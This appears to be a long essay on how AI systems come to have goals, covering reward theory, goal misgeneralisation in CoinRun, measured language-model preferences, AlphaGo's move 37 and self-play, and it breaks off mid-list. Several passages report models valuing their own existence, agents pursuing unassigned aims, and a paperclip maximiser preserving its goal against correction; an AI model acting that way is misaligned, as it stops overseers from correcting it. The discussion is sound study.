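- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who would accept no chance at all of a child's death in exchange for a higher salary violates this condition.
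- *Temporal γ-indifference*: this condition concerns what happens when the same event comes before different histories.

The last condition is what makes the reward Markov. Write $t \cdot h$ for a history that begins with event $t$ and continues with $h$, and $u$ for how good a history is. The condition then amounts to

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

An event at the start adds a fixed amount and multiplies the value of what follows by a factor between 0 and 1. The event can therefore shrink the differences between later outcomes but never reverse them. Alice's task violates this because pressing left in the red room makes right the better choice in the blue room, and vice versa.

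The first four conditions are the standard ones of utility theory. They are enough if rewards may depend on the whole history, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises $u$. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

The assumption most relevant to Dreyfus's account of needs is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Before the man in Dreyfus's example falls in love, he neither prefers a life with this particular woman nor is indifferent to it, because the question hasn't yet arisen for him. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that writing a goal as a reward function rules out incomparable options and values without a common measure. If Dreyfus is right about people, a reward function doesn't describe them accurately.

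This doesn't yet separate people from machines, because a programmer can give a machine incomplete preferences too. A program might use several reward functions and count one outcome as better than another only when it scores higher on all of them. Bowling and colleagues mention that economists have long had versions of utility theory that don't assume completeness.

In their 2025 proposal, Amir and colleagues similarly define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and what the agent observes after each. A hungry rat in a maze prefers distributions in which it probably reaches food, but orders them differently when it is thirsty. They then derive the agent's states from the goal by grouping equivalent experiences into classes, which they call telic states. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat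 every route there as equivalent. If she also wants coffee, the routes split into those that pass her favourite café and those that don't.

This formalizes their idea that goals and representations arise together, but the definition takes the preference as given. It describes what changes when the walker starts to want coffee, without explaining why she wants it.

### When "it only maximises a function" is empty

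*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that any policy that picks one definite action in each state maximises some reward function. The function gives +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 whenever it takes another. One could write such a function for a pharmacist who redesigns a label, or for a stone that stays where it is. So saying that a system only maximises a function can mean very little, though people often say it to dismiss the system's apparent purposes. The construction is consistent with the result about Alice and Bob, which is that sometimes no reward favours exactly the set of policies Alice would accept, even though some reward always favours a given single policy.

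The statement is informative only if it could be wrong. Someone has to name the function before seeing the behaviour, and the function has to be simpler than a list of everything the system does. It must also predict what the system will do in new conditions where other functions would predict something else. "AlphaZero maximises its chance of winning at chess" meets this standard because anyone can test whether the program plays to win from an unfamiliar position. The old argument also requires that the function that predicts the behaviour be the one the makers supplied.

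Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of such a test. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a system takes. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward function:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the plausibility of reward function $R$ before anyone saw the path, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take that path. The rival explanation is that the system is a "device", which follows some rule without optimising anything. A similar sum gives the probability of the path under that explanation. The path counts as goal-directed if it is more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

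They tried this in a small grid and allowed only reward functions that give reward for reaching one particular square, which excludes functions made to fit a path after it has been observed. After the goal moved, one simulated policy kept navigating to the square where the goal had been during training, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random when it started from a different square, and the test gave it a probability of 0.0674. They concede that the prior plausibilities are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

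### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues also gave an early demonstration that a system can learn to pursue something other than its training objective. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A program generated the levels, so the neural network that controlled the character could not succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

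The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels while its apparent goal did not match the reward. The reward function was correct, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same points throughout training, so the rewards did not favour learning one goal over the other.

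Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a later replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

It's also hard to say what the original agent's goal was, even though its reward function favoured the coin. Like many such systems, it had one component that chose actions, its policy, and another that estimated value. Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates for 950 images with and without a coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest near the end wall, so the researchers changed the game to let the character run through the wall. If the policy had been seeking the places with the highest estimates, the character would have stayed at the wall or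 come back. Instead, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had started as an intermediate goal, and the agent kept pursuing it even when half the keys were useless.

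That resembles the test of goal formation suggested earlier, but the network had stopped learning, so it could not drop the habit. An agent that could still learn but kept collecting useless keys would be a more convincing case.

These results are evidence that a machine may not pursue what its makers rewarded, even when they fixed the reward. They give less support to the idea that a machine can discover what it wants in Dreyfus's sense. The CoinRun agent moved to the right because of how its training levels were laid out, not because it had tried several things and found that one suited it.

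Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for reproductive success but has produced people who tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar distinction for bacteria. It places one terminal goal at the level of generations, and instrumental goals, such as swimming towards nutrients or keeping acidity steady, within a single lifetime. The comparison gives reason to expect a gap between what a process selects for and what its products pursue, but it doesn't predict how wide the gap will be in a given machine.

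### Preferences measured in language models

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further, often on rewards based on human judgements. Neither objective lists what the model should prefer across the many situations people ask it about. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure such preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words and fitting a utility function to the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, and some of the fitted utility functions included preferences that no developer would have wanted, such as valuing an AI's own existence above some people's.

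A forced-choice question requires a model to name one of two outcomes even if it has no preference between them, so the method can make its preferences look more complete than they are. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences language models express can be very unstable when researchers change how they present the question. Even if a model's answers were consistent, it might not act on them. A utility function fitted to those answers is evidence about the model's goals only if it also predicts what the model does when it has a task and can affect the outcome.

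Conduct is better evidence than answers, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing pursued aims that nobody had assigned to them.

### Fixed objectives and drifting goals

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems' goals fit what people want, worry both about objectives that are fixed and wrong and about goals that change. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions game-playing systems that move in circles indefinitely because this collects rewards. Such a system scores well on its reward function, but its designers need to rewrite the function. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward function that needed no correction, and more varied training helped. Dung suggests that the reward function seems to determine a trained system's final goal, but the CoinRun result suggests that the training conditions matter too.

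A capable system might also protect whatever goal it ends up with. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) includes "goal content integrity", or keeping one's final goal unchanged, among the intermediate goals that this literature catalogues. The mathematician Olle Häggström explains the reasoning in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and it considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

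A machine with a reason to preserve its goal is less likely to drift from a good one, but it has the same reason to resist people who try to correct a bad one.

Häggström allows for cases in which a machine would change its final goal. In one of his examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the other machine will instead create and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser then rewrites its goal, because that leads to more paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the maximiser couldn't just see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström replied that a machine which switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make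 paperclips until a worthier goal turns up".

This reply comes close to making the claim true by definition, since any change of final goal would show that the goal had been something else all along. The claim has content only if someone says in advance which changes the supposed deeper goal permits.

Häggström's argument also assumes an agent that compares its options by a single standard and controls changes to its own goals. The CoinRun agent had no such standard. Training also changes a network's weights without the network choosing the changes, so its goals can drift even when it would have had reason to keep them.

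### Intelligence that reflects on its goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon ask whether a highly intelligent machine would keep a foolish goal. They criticise an argument with two premises that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

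Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. The claim about superintelligence concerns *general intelligence*, like that of people but greater, and people can reflect on their goals and revise them. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

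Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't suppose it would realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They think a machine that can consider its power supply should also be able to consider whether winning is worth it.

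But the general in Müller and Cannon's example reframes the problem to win the war, and she never questions whether to fight it. They are right to distinguish her skill at problem framing from finding means within a fixed frame, but she forms no new final goal. An AlphaGo+++ that thought about its power supply would also be reframing its problem without forming a new final goal.

Häggström replies that all the intelligence in these examples is instrumental. He also finds "accessible" ambiguous, since a machine may be able to consider a thought without being able to conclude that it's true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. To a machine that measures everything by games of Go won, "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" is also false, because the number of games won is one of the things held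 equal. The machine would therefore reject the claim no matter how intelligent it was.

Dung argues that a superintelligence may be able to reconsider its goals and write excellent papers on ethics, but if it only wants to make paperclips, it has no reason to change. He gives two answers to the objection that people do revise their final goals. The first is that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This fits badly with people who starve themselves for a cause. The second answer is stronger. Even if human goals and intelligence are linked, a machine's goals may come from a training process that is independent of its reasoning.

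*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation between intelligence and goals. It argues that intelligence is inherently value-laden, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but AlphaZero became very good at chess without needing to survive anything, so the argument doesn't obviously extend to trained machines. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever its reward function. If only some reward functions can produce such broad ability, a machine's intelligence would limit which goals it could have.

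Häggström concedes that he could also be wrong if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. The paperclip maximiser would then give up its goal, and his reply to Lindenfors would have assumed what it needed to prove. Dung doubts that the compulsion would help. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude only that it had never made a sincere moral judgement.

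Dreyfus thought people had an advantage over machines because they try out goals until something resonates. Häggström thinks this may instead show confusion, since people lack clear insight into what their final goals are, or whether they have any, and this leaves them open to outside influence. A machine that sticks to making paperclips at least has a clear goal. Both descriptions fit the man who falls in love, and he is just as able to change under Häggström's.

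Following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If one moral truth binds every intelligent agent, it could settle at only one point. The number of possible endpoints may also lie between these extremes, and designers would then have to choose a starting goal that leads to a good one. Häggström also allows that the goal might never settle, in which case even a well-chosen starting goal would give no lasting protection.

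## How AlphaGo arrived at a move no expert expected

Nothing AlphaGo did during its match with Lee Sedol could change what counted as winning. Yet in the second game it played a move that its own model of human play had assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later worked on the same principles, though Halina reports that it had trained on 100 million games or more.

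### What the networks learned

The first network learned to predict human moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. For each position from the expert games, training adjusted the network's weights to make the human's move slightly more probable. On positions outside its training set, the network's first choice matched the human's 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. At this stage, a move that differed from the human's counted as wrong even if it was better.

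Silver and colleagues then copied this policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received no reward until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After the game, the procedure changed the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

where $\rho$ stands for the network's weights, $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gave to the move $a_t$ that it played in position $s_t$, and $z$ is the result. A win makes all of the network's moves in that game more probable, including its blunders, and a loss makes them all less probable. This is a crude way to assign credit, but over 1.28 million games good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The copy went on to win more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

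Silver and colleagues trained the value network, which predicts the winner from a position, on another 30 million self-play games. They had first tried complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the network memorised results and did much worse on new games. They therefore took only one position from each self-play game. The human-prediction network played the opening moves, the program then made one legal move at random, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The value network learned to predict the result from the position straight after the random move, so it trained on millions of boards where the latest move was one that few experts would consider.

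### How the search chooses a move

During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by running simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every position already in the tree, follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move $a$ in position $s$, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
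- $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability of the move, which comes from a policy network before any search.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and $\sum_b N(s,b)$ is the total for all moves from that position.
- $c$ is the exploration constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5.

The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them, so the choice depends more and more on $Q$.

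The prior comes from the network that predicts human moves, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the human-prediction network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had concentrated on the single best one. Self-play influenced the search through the value network.

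When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network makes its prediction, and a small, fast policy plays the game out to the end. This fast policy matches human moves only 24 per cent of the time but chooses a move in two millionths of a second. AlphaGo averages the prediction and the result of the playout, then uses that number to update $Q$ for every move on the path. When the search ends, it plays the move with the most visits, because a high average may come from a few lucky simulations. If the most visited move doesn't also have the highest average, it searches for longer.

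An illustrative example, with invented values except for the prior and the constant, shows how an unlikely move can win this contest. Suppose AlphaGo has run 100,000 simulations from the current position and has never tried a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so the move's bonus is

$$5 \times 0.0001 \times \frac{316}{1+0} \approx 0.16$$

If we count the unlikely move's average as 0 until there is a result, its score equals its bonus, about 0.16. Suppose the move people prefer has a prior of 0.5 and 60,000 visits, and its average has fallen to 0.14 as the search found good replies to it. Its bonus is $5 \times 0.5 \times 316/60{,}001 \approx 0.013$, so its score is about 0.153. If no other move scores higher, the next simulation tries the unlikely one.

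If the first evaluation is 0.3, the bonus halves to 0.08 but the score rises to 0.38, and the search tries the move again. After 99 visits the bonus is negligible, at under 0.002. If the average stays at 0.3, the move keeps getting simulations and overtakes the favourite after roughly 60,000 of them. But if the first evaluation is −0.2, the score drops below zero. With everything else unchanged, the search wouldn't try the move again until the total reached about two million simulations.

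The move's average also depends on the opponent's replies. After about 40 visits to the move, AlphaGo adds the resulting position to the tree and starts comparing the replies by the same formula, from the opponent's side. If one reply refutes the move, more and more simulations go through that reply and the move's average falls.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said at a press conference during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. At that rate, 100,000 simulations would take about ten seconds if each evaluates one position.

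### Move 37

AlphaGo played black in the second game, on 10 March 2016. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Wired's report that AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played just beneath a single white stone elsewhere. Go players call this a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's to limit its territory. The shoulder hit was a known technique, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use the third line for territory and the fourth for influence, which is the effect of stones on the area around them.

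One commentator checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Fan Hui told Wired, "It's not a human move." Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, and he resigned after 211 moves. Lee says on DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move: "I changed my mind. Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The figure of 1 in 10,000 was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, and it came from a neural network rather than a count of how often people had played such moves. Checking a probability this small takes tens of thousands of comparable cases, so the figure is better evidence that the move was rare than of exactly how rare it was. AlphaGo also rescaled the network's probabilities before using them in the search, so the prior in the formula may not have been exactly 0.0001.

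The version of AlphaGo that played Lee began its search from priors learned from human games, and those priors counted against move 37. The move's average value had to be high enough to outweigh them. In a text for an exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London, Fan Hui attributes the move to decisions free of the tradition and teaching of human play, which is only partly right for this version.

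Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that this high value must have come from the value network, since the fast policy had learned from human games and only self-play could have discovered the move's worth. It is plausible that the value network rated the move highly, given how it was exposed to random moves. But the playouts may also have given it a high value, because the fast policy only had to continue the game from the position after move 37, which it could do well without being likely to choose the move itself.

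Bailey also doubts that AlphaGo was bound to play the move, partly because she thinks the search might never have sampled it. But the search follows the move with the highest score rather than drawing moves at random, and the bonus for an untried move keeps growing with the total number of simulations. In the example, that bonus is still only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, so time could run out before the search tries the move. She is right that chance plays a part during a game, because the fast policy samples its moves from its probabilities and AlphaGo randomly rotates or reflects the board before each network evaluation. If the leading moves were close, a second search of the same position could have ended differently.

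DeepMind calls the move pivotal, but AlphaGo's win in that game isn't enough to establish this. Someone would have to compare the move with AlphaGo's next-best move in the same position.

### Lee's move 78

Lee lost the first three games and won the fourth. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee, playing White, made move 78, which the professional commentator Michael Redmond called brilliant. Google gives this move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as AlphaGo's unexpected move.

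AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Hassabis first tweeted that the program "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of its value network. According to WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), that output was around 70 per cent at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

AlphaGo had not prepared for Lee's move, possibly because the move had a low prior. At a position deeper in the tree that the search has visited 1,000 times, an untried reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of only 0.016, so the search rarely tries it. But a low prior can't explain why AlphaGo's estimate was still much too high at move 79, when Lee's stone was on the board and AlphaGo was searching from that position. The same kinds of evaluation that misjudged Lee's move in game four had supported an unusual move in game two.

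Lee's move might not have worked against a stronger program. AI Sensei's review of the game, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), reports that the later engine KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. But the move did work against AlphaGo. Hassabis applies the same standard to move 37 when he writes that anyone can play an original move at random, but a creative one has to work.

### Why AlphaGo gave points away

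AlphaGo's criterion for success is visible when it conflicts with what people expect of a strong player. In May 2017, a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Hassabis explaining that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and takes the path it evaluates as most certain. The games against Lee have no final margins to compare because they all ended in resignation.

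Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win 80 per cent of the time and otherwise to a loss, while another leads to a half-point win 90 per cent of the time and otherwise to a loss. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the first move has an expected value of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and the second $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. AlphaGo would choose the second, even though its wins are 19.5 points smaller. If two moves are both certain to win, they have the same expected value, so AlphaGo has no reason to choose the one that wins by more.

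The criterion also leads to worse play when a player is behind. Losing by one point is as bad as losing by fifty, so AlphaGo had no reason to keep a loss small, as a program that maximised its score would have. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161 in game four, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. He notes that its play deteriorated sharply once its chance of winning had dropped.

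Anyone who knew that AlphaGo aimed to win, not to maximise its score, could have predicted that it would give up points for safety. Knowing this is much less help in predicting its next move. According to an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, people can no longer explain a chess program's moves by its tastes or weaknesses, and can only say that a move leads to a future win.

### What was fixed when AlphaGo played the move

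DeepMind had fixed the program in advance, including the exploration constant and the equal weighting of the value network and the playouts. Training had set the networks' weights, and the search didn't change them. DeepMind had also fixed the success criterion and a rule to resign when the estimated chance of winning fell below 10 per cent.

The rules and representation were also fixed, and the inputs contained some human judgement about Go. They marked whether a stone could be captured in a ladder (a sequence of threats) and whether a move was "sensible", meaning legal and not a waste of the player's own safe space. These hints contributed little to predicting human moves, since the network's accuracy fell only from 57 to 55.7 per cent when its input was limited to the board and the recent moves.

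People chose AlphaGo's task and, in Seoul, its opponent. Lee's moves helped determine the positions AlphaGo faced, as any opponent's would.

AlphaGo's designers left only its intermediate goals largely open. AlphaGo had no input that measured influence, for example, but *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which it gave up secure territory for influence across the whole board. In another game, it played six stones along the second line to keep White's stones apart, although according to a Go proverb, playing there leads only to defeat. DeepMind published the article, and Fan is Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, but anyone who can read a game record can check these moves. Saying that the moves served goals is an interpretation, since the search stores only priors, visit counts and averages.

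Such goals are short-lived. Once both players have moved, AlphaGo keeps the part of its search tree that follows from the current position and discards the rest. If keeping White's stones apart no longer raises the estimated chance of winning, nothing in the program makes AlphaGo continue to pursue that goal. Move 37 is therefore strong evidence that designers need not supply intermediate goals, but it gives no reason to think AlphaGo formed a goal that could persist after it stopped being useful.

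### Insight by search

Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. Psychologists usually define insight as the sudden appearance of a complete solution without trial and error. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a string too long for a bird to raise in a single pull. On their first attempt, some ravens pull up a length of string, hold it underfoot and pull again until they reach the food. Researchers who credit the birds with insight suppose that the ravens ran through the sequence in their heads beforehand.

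Halina thinks tree search does something similar. AlphaGo can follow a move's consequences and reject the move before playing it, and its exploration bonus leads it to consider moves that its policy network doesn't recommend. But she finds that AlphaGo lacks a second ability that psychologists associate with insight, the ability to understand things in terms that carry over to other domains. Its knowledge applies only to standard Go, whereas a bird that understands how string behaves might use string for another purpose.

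The mechanism partly supports Halina's first point. In the worked example, AlphaGo chooses the unlikely move because simulations of it keep returning good results. This is trial and error inside a model before AlphaGo plays anything, as the birds' rehearsal supposedly is. But psychologists give animals unfamiliar problems so that past practice can't explain their success, whereas AlphaGo had practised on tens of millions of games. If the value network rated the position after move 37 highly on its first evaluation, the move owed more to practice than to working through consequences. One could test this by giving the same networks the position before the move and counting how many simulations it takes for move 37 to rank first. A higher count would fit Halina's comparison better.

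Halina's explanation of why people had missed such moves is also persuasive. Psychologists call the difficulty of seeing a new use for a familiar object "functional fixedness". For example, people given a box of tacks and asked to fix a lit candle to a wall rarely think of using the box as a shelf. Halina suggests that proverbs about the second line have the same effect on Go players. AlphaGo's human priors gave it a statistical version of this habit, but its search could override them when the results were good enough.

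### Whether the initiative was the designers'

Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* argues that AlphaGo showed no more insight in move 37 than in its most ordinary moves, and that it chose moves only because its training data suggested they were good. It credits the creative initiative entirely to the DeepMind team, who had the idea of letting AlphaGo play against itself.

The first claim is correct about the procedure, because AlphaGo applies the same formula to every move. But the same procedure can produce results of very different value, just as a chemist may make a discovery using the same methods as on a routine day.

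The second claim leaves out the search. Silver and colleagues compared versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed, using a rating scale on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games. The network trained to predict human moves rated 1,517 on its own, and the complete program on a single machine rated 2,890. Most of AlphaGo's strength therefore came from the parts added to that network. The human games were evidence against move 37, so they can't be the reason AlphaGo chose it.

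The claim about initiative is right about the choice of Go, the criterion and the training method, which all came from people. Google's statement after the match also called AlphaGo "a human achievement". But the team had not thought of move 37 and could not have told AlphaGo to play it. Its members deserve credit for building a system that could find such moves, but they did not find this one. If "initiative" means deciding what to aim for, Mind Matters is right about the final goal but wrong about AlphaGo's intermediate goals.

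### Exploration only

A more precise objection is that move 37 was only what Boden calls exploratory creativity. This is true if the space being explored is defined by the rules of Go, because AlphaGo's search considers only legal moves.

Halina's claim that AlphaGo was transformational is about how professionals think about Go. But AlphaGo's search did not change the network it used to predict human moves. When the search found a good move that the network had rated very unlikely, it raised the move's average value and visit count only in the current search tree. If the same position had come up in a later game, AlphaGo would have started again from the same low probability.

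Human players did revise their ideas about how to play. Baker and Fan report that AlphaGo often invaded a corner early, at the point where the third lines cross, and left out exchanges that the textbook sequence included. At least one professional soon tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, adopted another of AlphaGo's variations and won. Halina quotes Lee as saying he was most surprised that moves people may have thought creative "were actually conventional". On this evidence, AlphaGo explored possible moves, while people transformed the way Go was played by changing what they taught and tried, though they still judged the new moves by whether those moves led to wins.

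## What self-play adds, and whether it is open-ended

AlphaGo's search could find a good move that its policy network had rated very unlikely, but the network learned nothing from the discovery. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which trained its network on what the search found. It began with random play and learned entirely from games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that gives both a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. During a training game, a search like AlphaGo's, but without the fast playouts, picks the moves for both sides. Training then shifts the network's prediction for each position towards the actual result. It also shifts the move probabilities towards the share of simulations that the search spent on each move:

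$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that tried move $a$. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.02, but simulations of that move turn out well, so the search uses 400 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The target for that move is 0.25, so training raises the network's probability for it a little. When a similar position comes up in a later game, the search tries the move sooner and has more simulations left for the moves that follow. The improved network therefore strengthens the search, which then produces better targets for further training.

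### How self-play makes its own opponents

The same network plays both sides, so the opponent improves whenever the program does. If the program discovers an attack, it soon has to play against that attack, and finding a defence then wins more games. Once it has the defence, it needs a better attack to win, so it learns each in turn without a person deciding what should come next.

Self-play also keeps the games close, which makes their results more informative. A beginner who plays only champions loses whether she plays well or badly, so she can't learn from the results which of her moves helped. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result for a player who wins with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for evenly matched players, but only about 0.01 for someone who wins 99 per cent of the time.

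What counts as a win stays the same during self-play, but beating the latest opponent takes more and more skill, so a fixed criterion can produce a changing series of tasks.

But self-play doesn't guarantee progress. In rock, paper, scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, and then with rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the last is no better than the first. Playing against a mixture of earlier versions, as AlphaGo did, reduces this risk.

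### What later systems left open

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and dropped most of AlphaGo's handmade inputs, such as the marks for ladders. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) cites an Elo rating of 5,185 for it. No human Go player has passed 3,900. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Taken literally, this gap means that a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600, but the program's rating comes from games against other programs.

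AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. It had no human games to copy, and nothing in its objective rewarded humanlike play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that it nonetheless learned many human chess concepts, which researchers could identify in the trained network's internal activity.

AlphaZero's search still needed the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each move. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts the next list and any reward after a given action, and a third estimates good moves and the likely result. MuZero plans with these lists. Training shapes them only to help predict rewards, results and the search's own choices, so they don't have to depict the board. With this learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board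 games and also learned dozens of Atari video games. It therefore developed its own representation of the game to plan with, which is part of framing a problem. But people still supplied its inputs, possible actions and rewards, and the real rules still governed the games it played.

AlphaStar, also from 2019, plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. Strategies in the game can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so DeepMind trained a league of agents. The main agents tried to beat everyone, while others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. The league kept frozen copies of its members as opponents and matched agents more often with those they tended to lose to. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. But it started by imitating human games, which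 AlphaGo Zero did not, so in that respect its designers left less open.

In XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, a program combines landscapes and games into tasks for an agent to learn, so DeepMind no longer writes the list of tasks by hand. According to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), XLand's successor, XLand2, has 25 billion possible task variants. DeepMind used XLand2 to train an agent called AdA, and the training procedure favoured tasks from which the agent had the most to learn. AdA gradually learned to solve tasks it had never trained on, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

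The success criterion in XLand changes from task to task, but the agent, AdA, doesn't set it. A program chooses it from a range that people defined, much as an owner changes the setting on a thermostat.

### Hide-and-seek

Non-experts can see what competitors learn from each other more easily in hide-and-seek than in board games. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) simulated a game with up to three hiders and three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock it in place so the other team can't move it. The seekers must stand still for the first 40 per cent of each game. After that, at every step, the hiders receive 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far outside the play area. They receive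 no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chase and the hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter.
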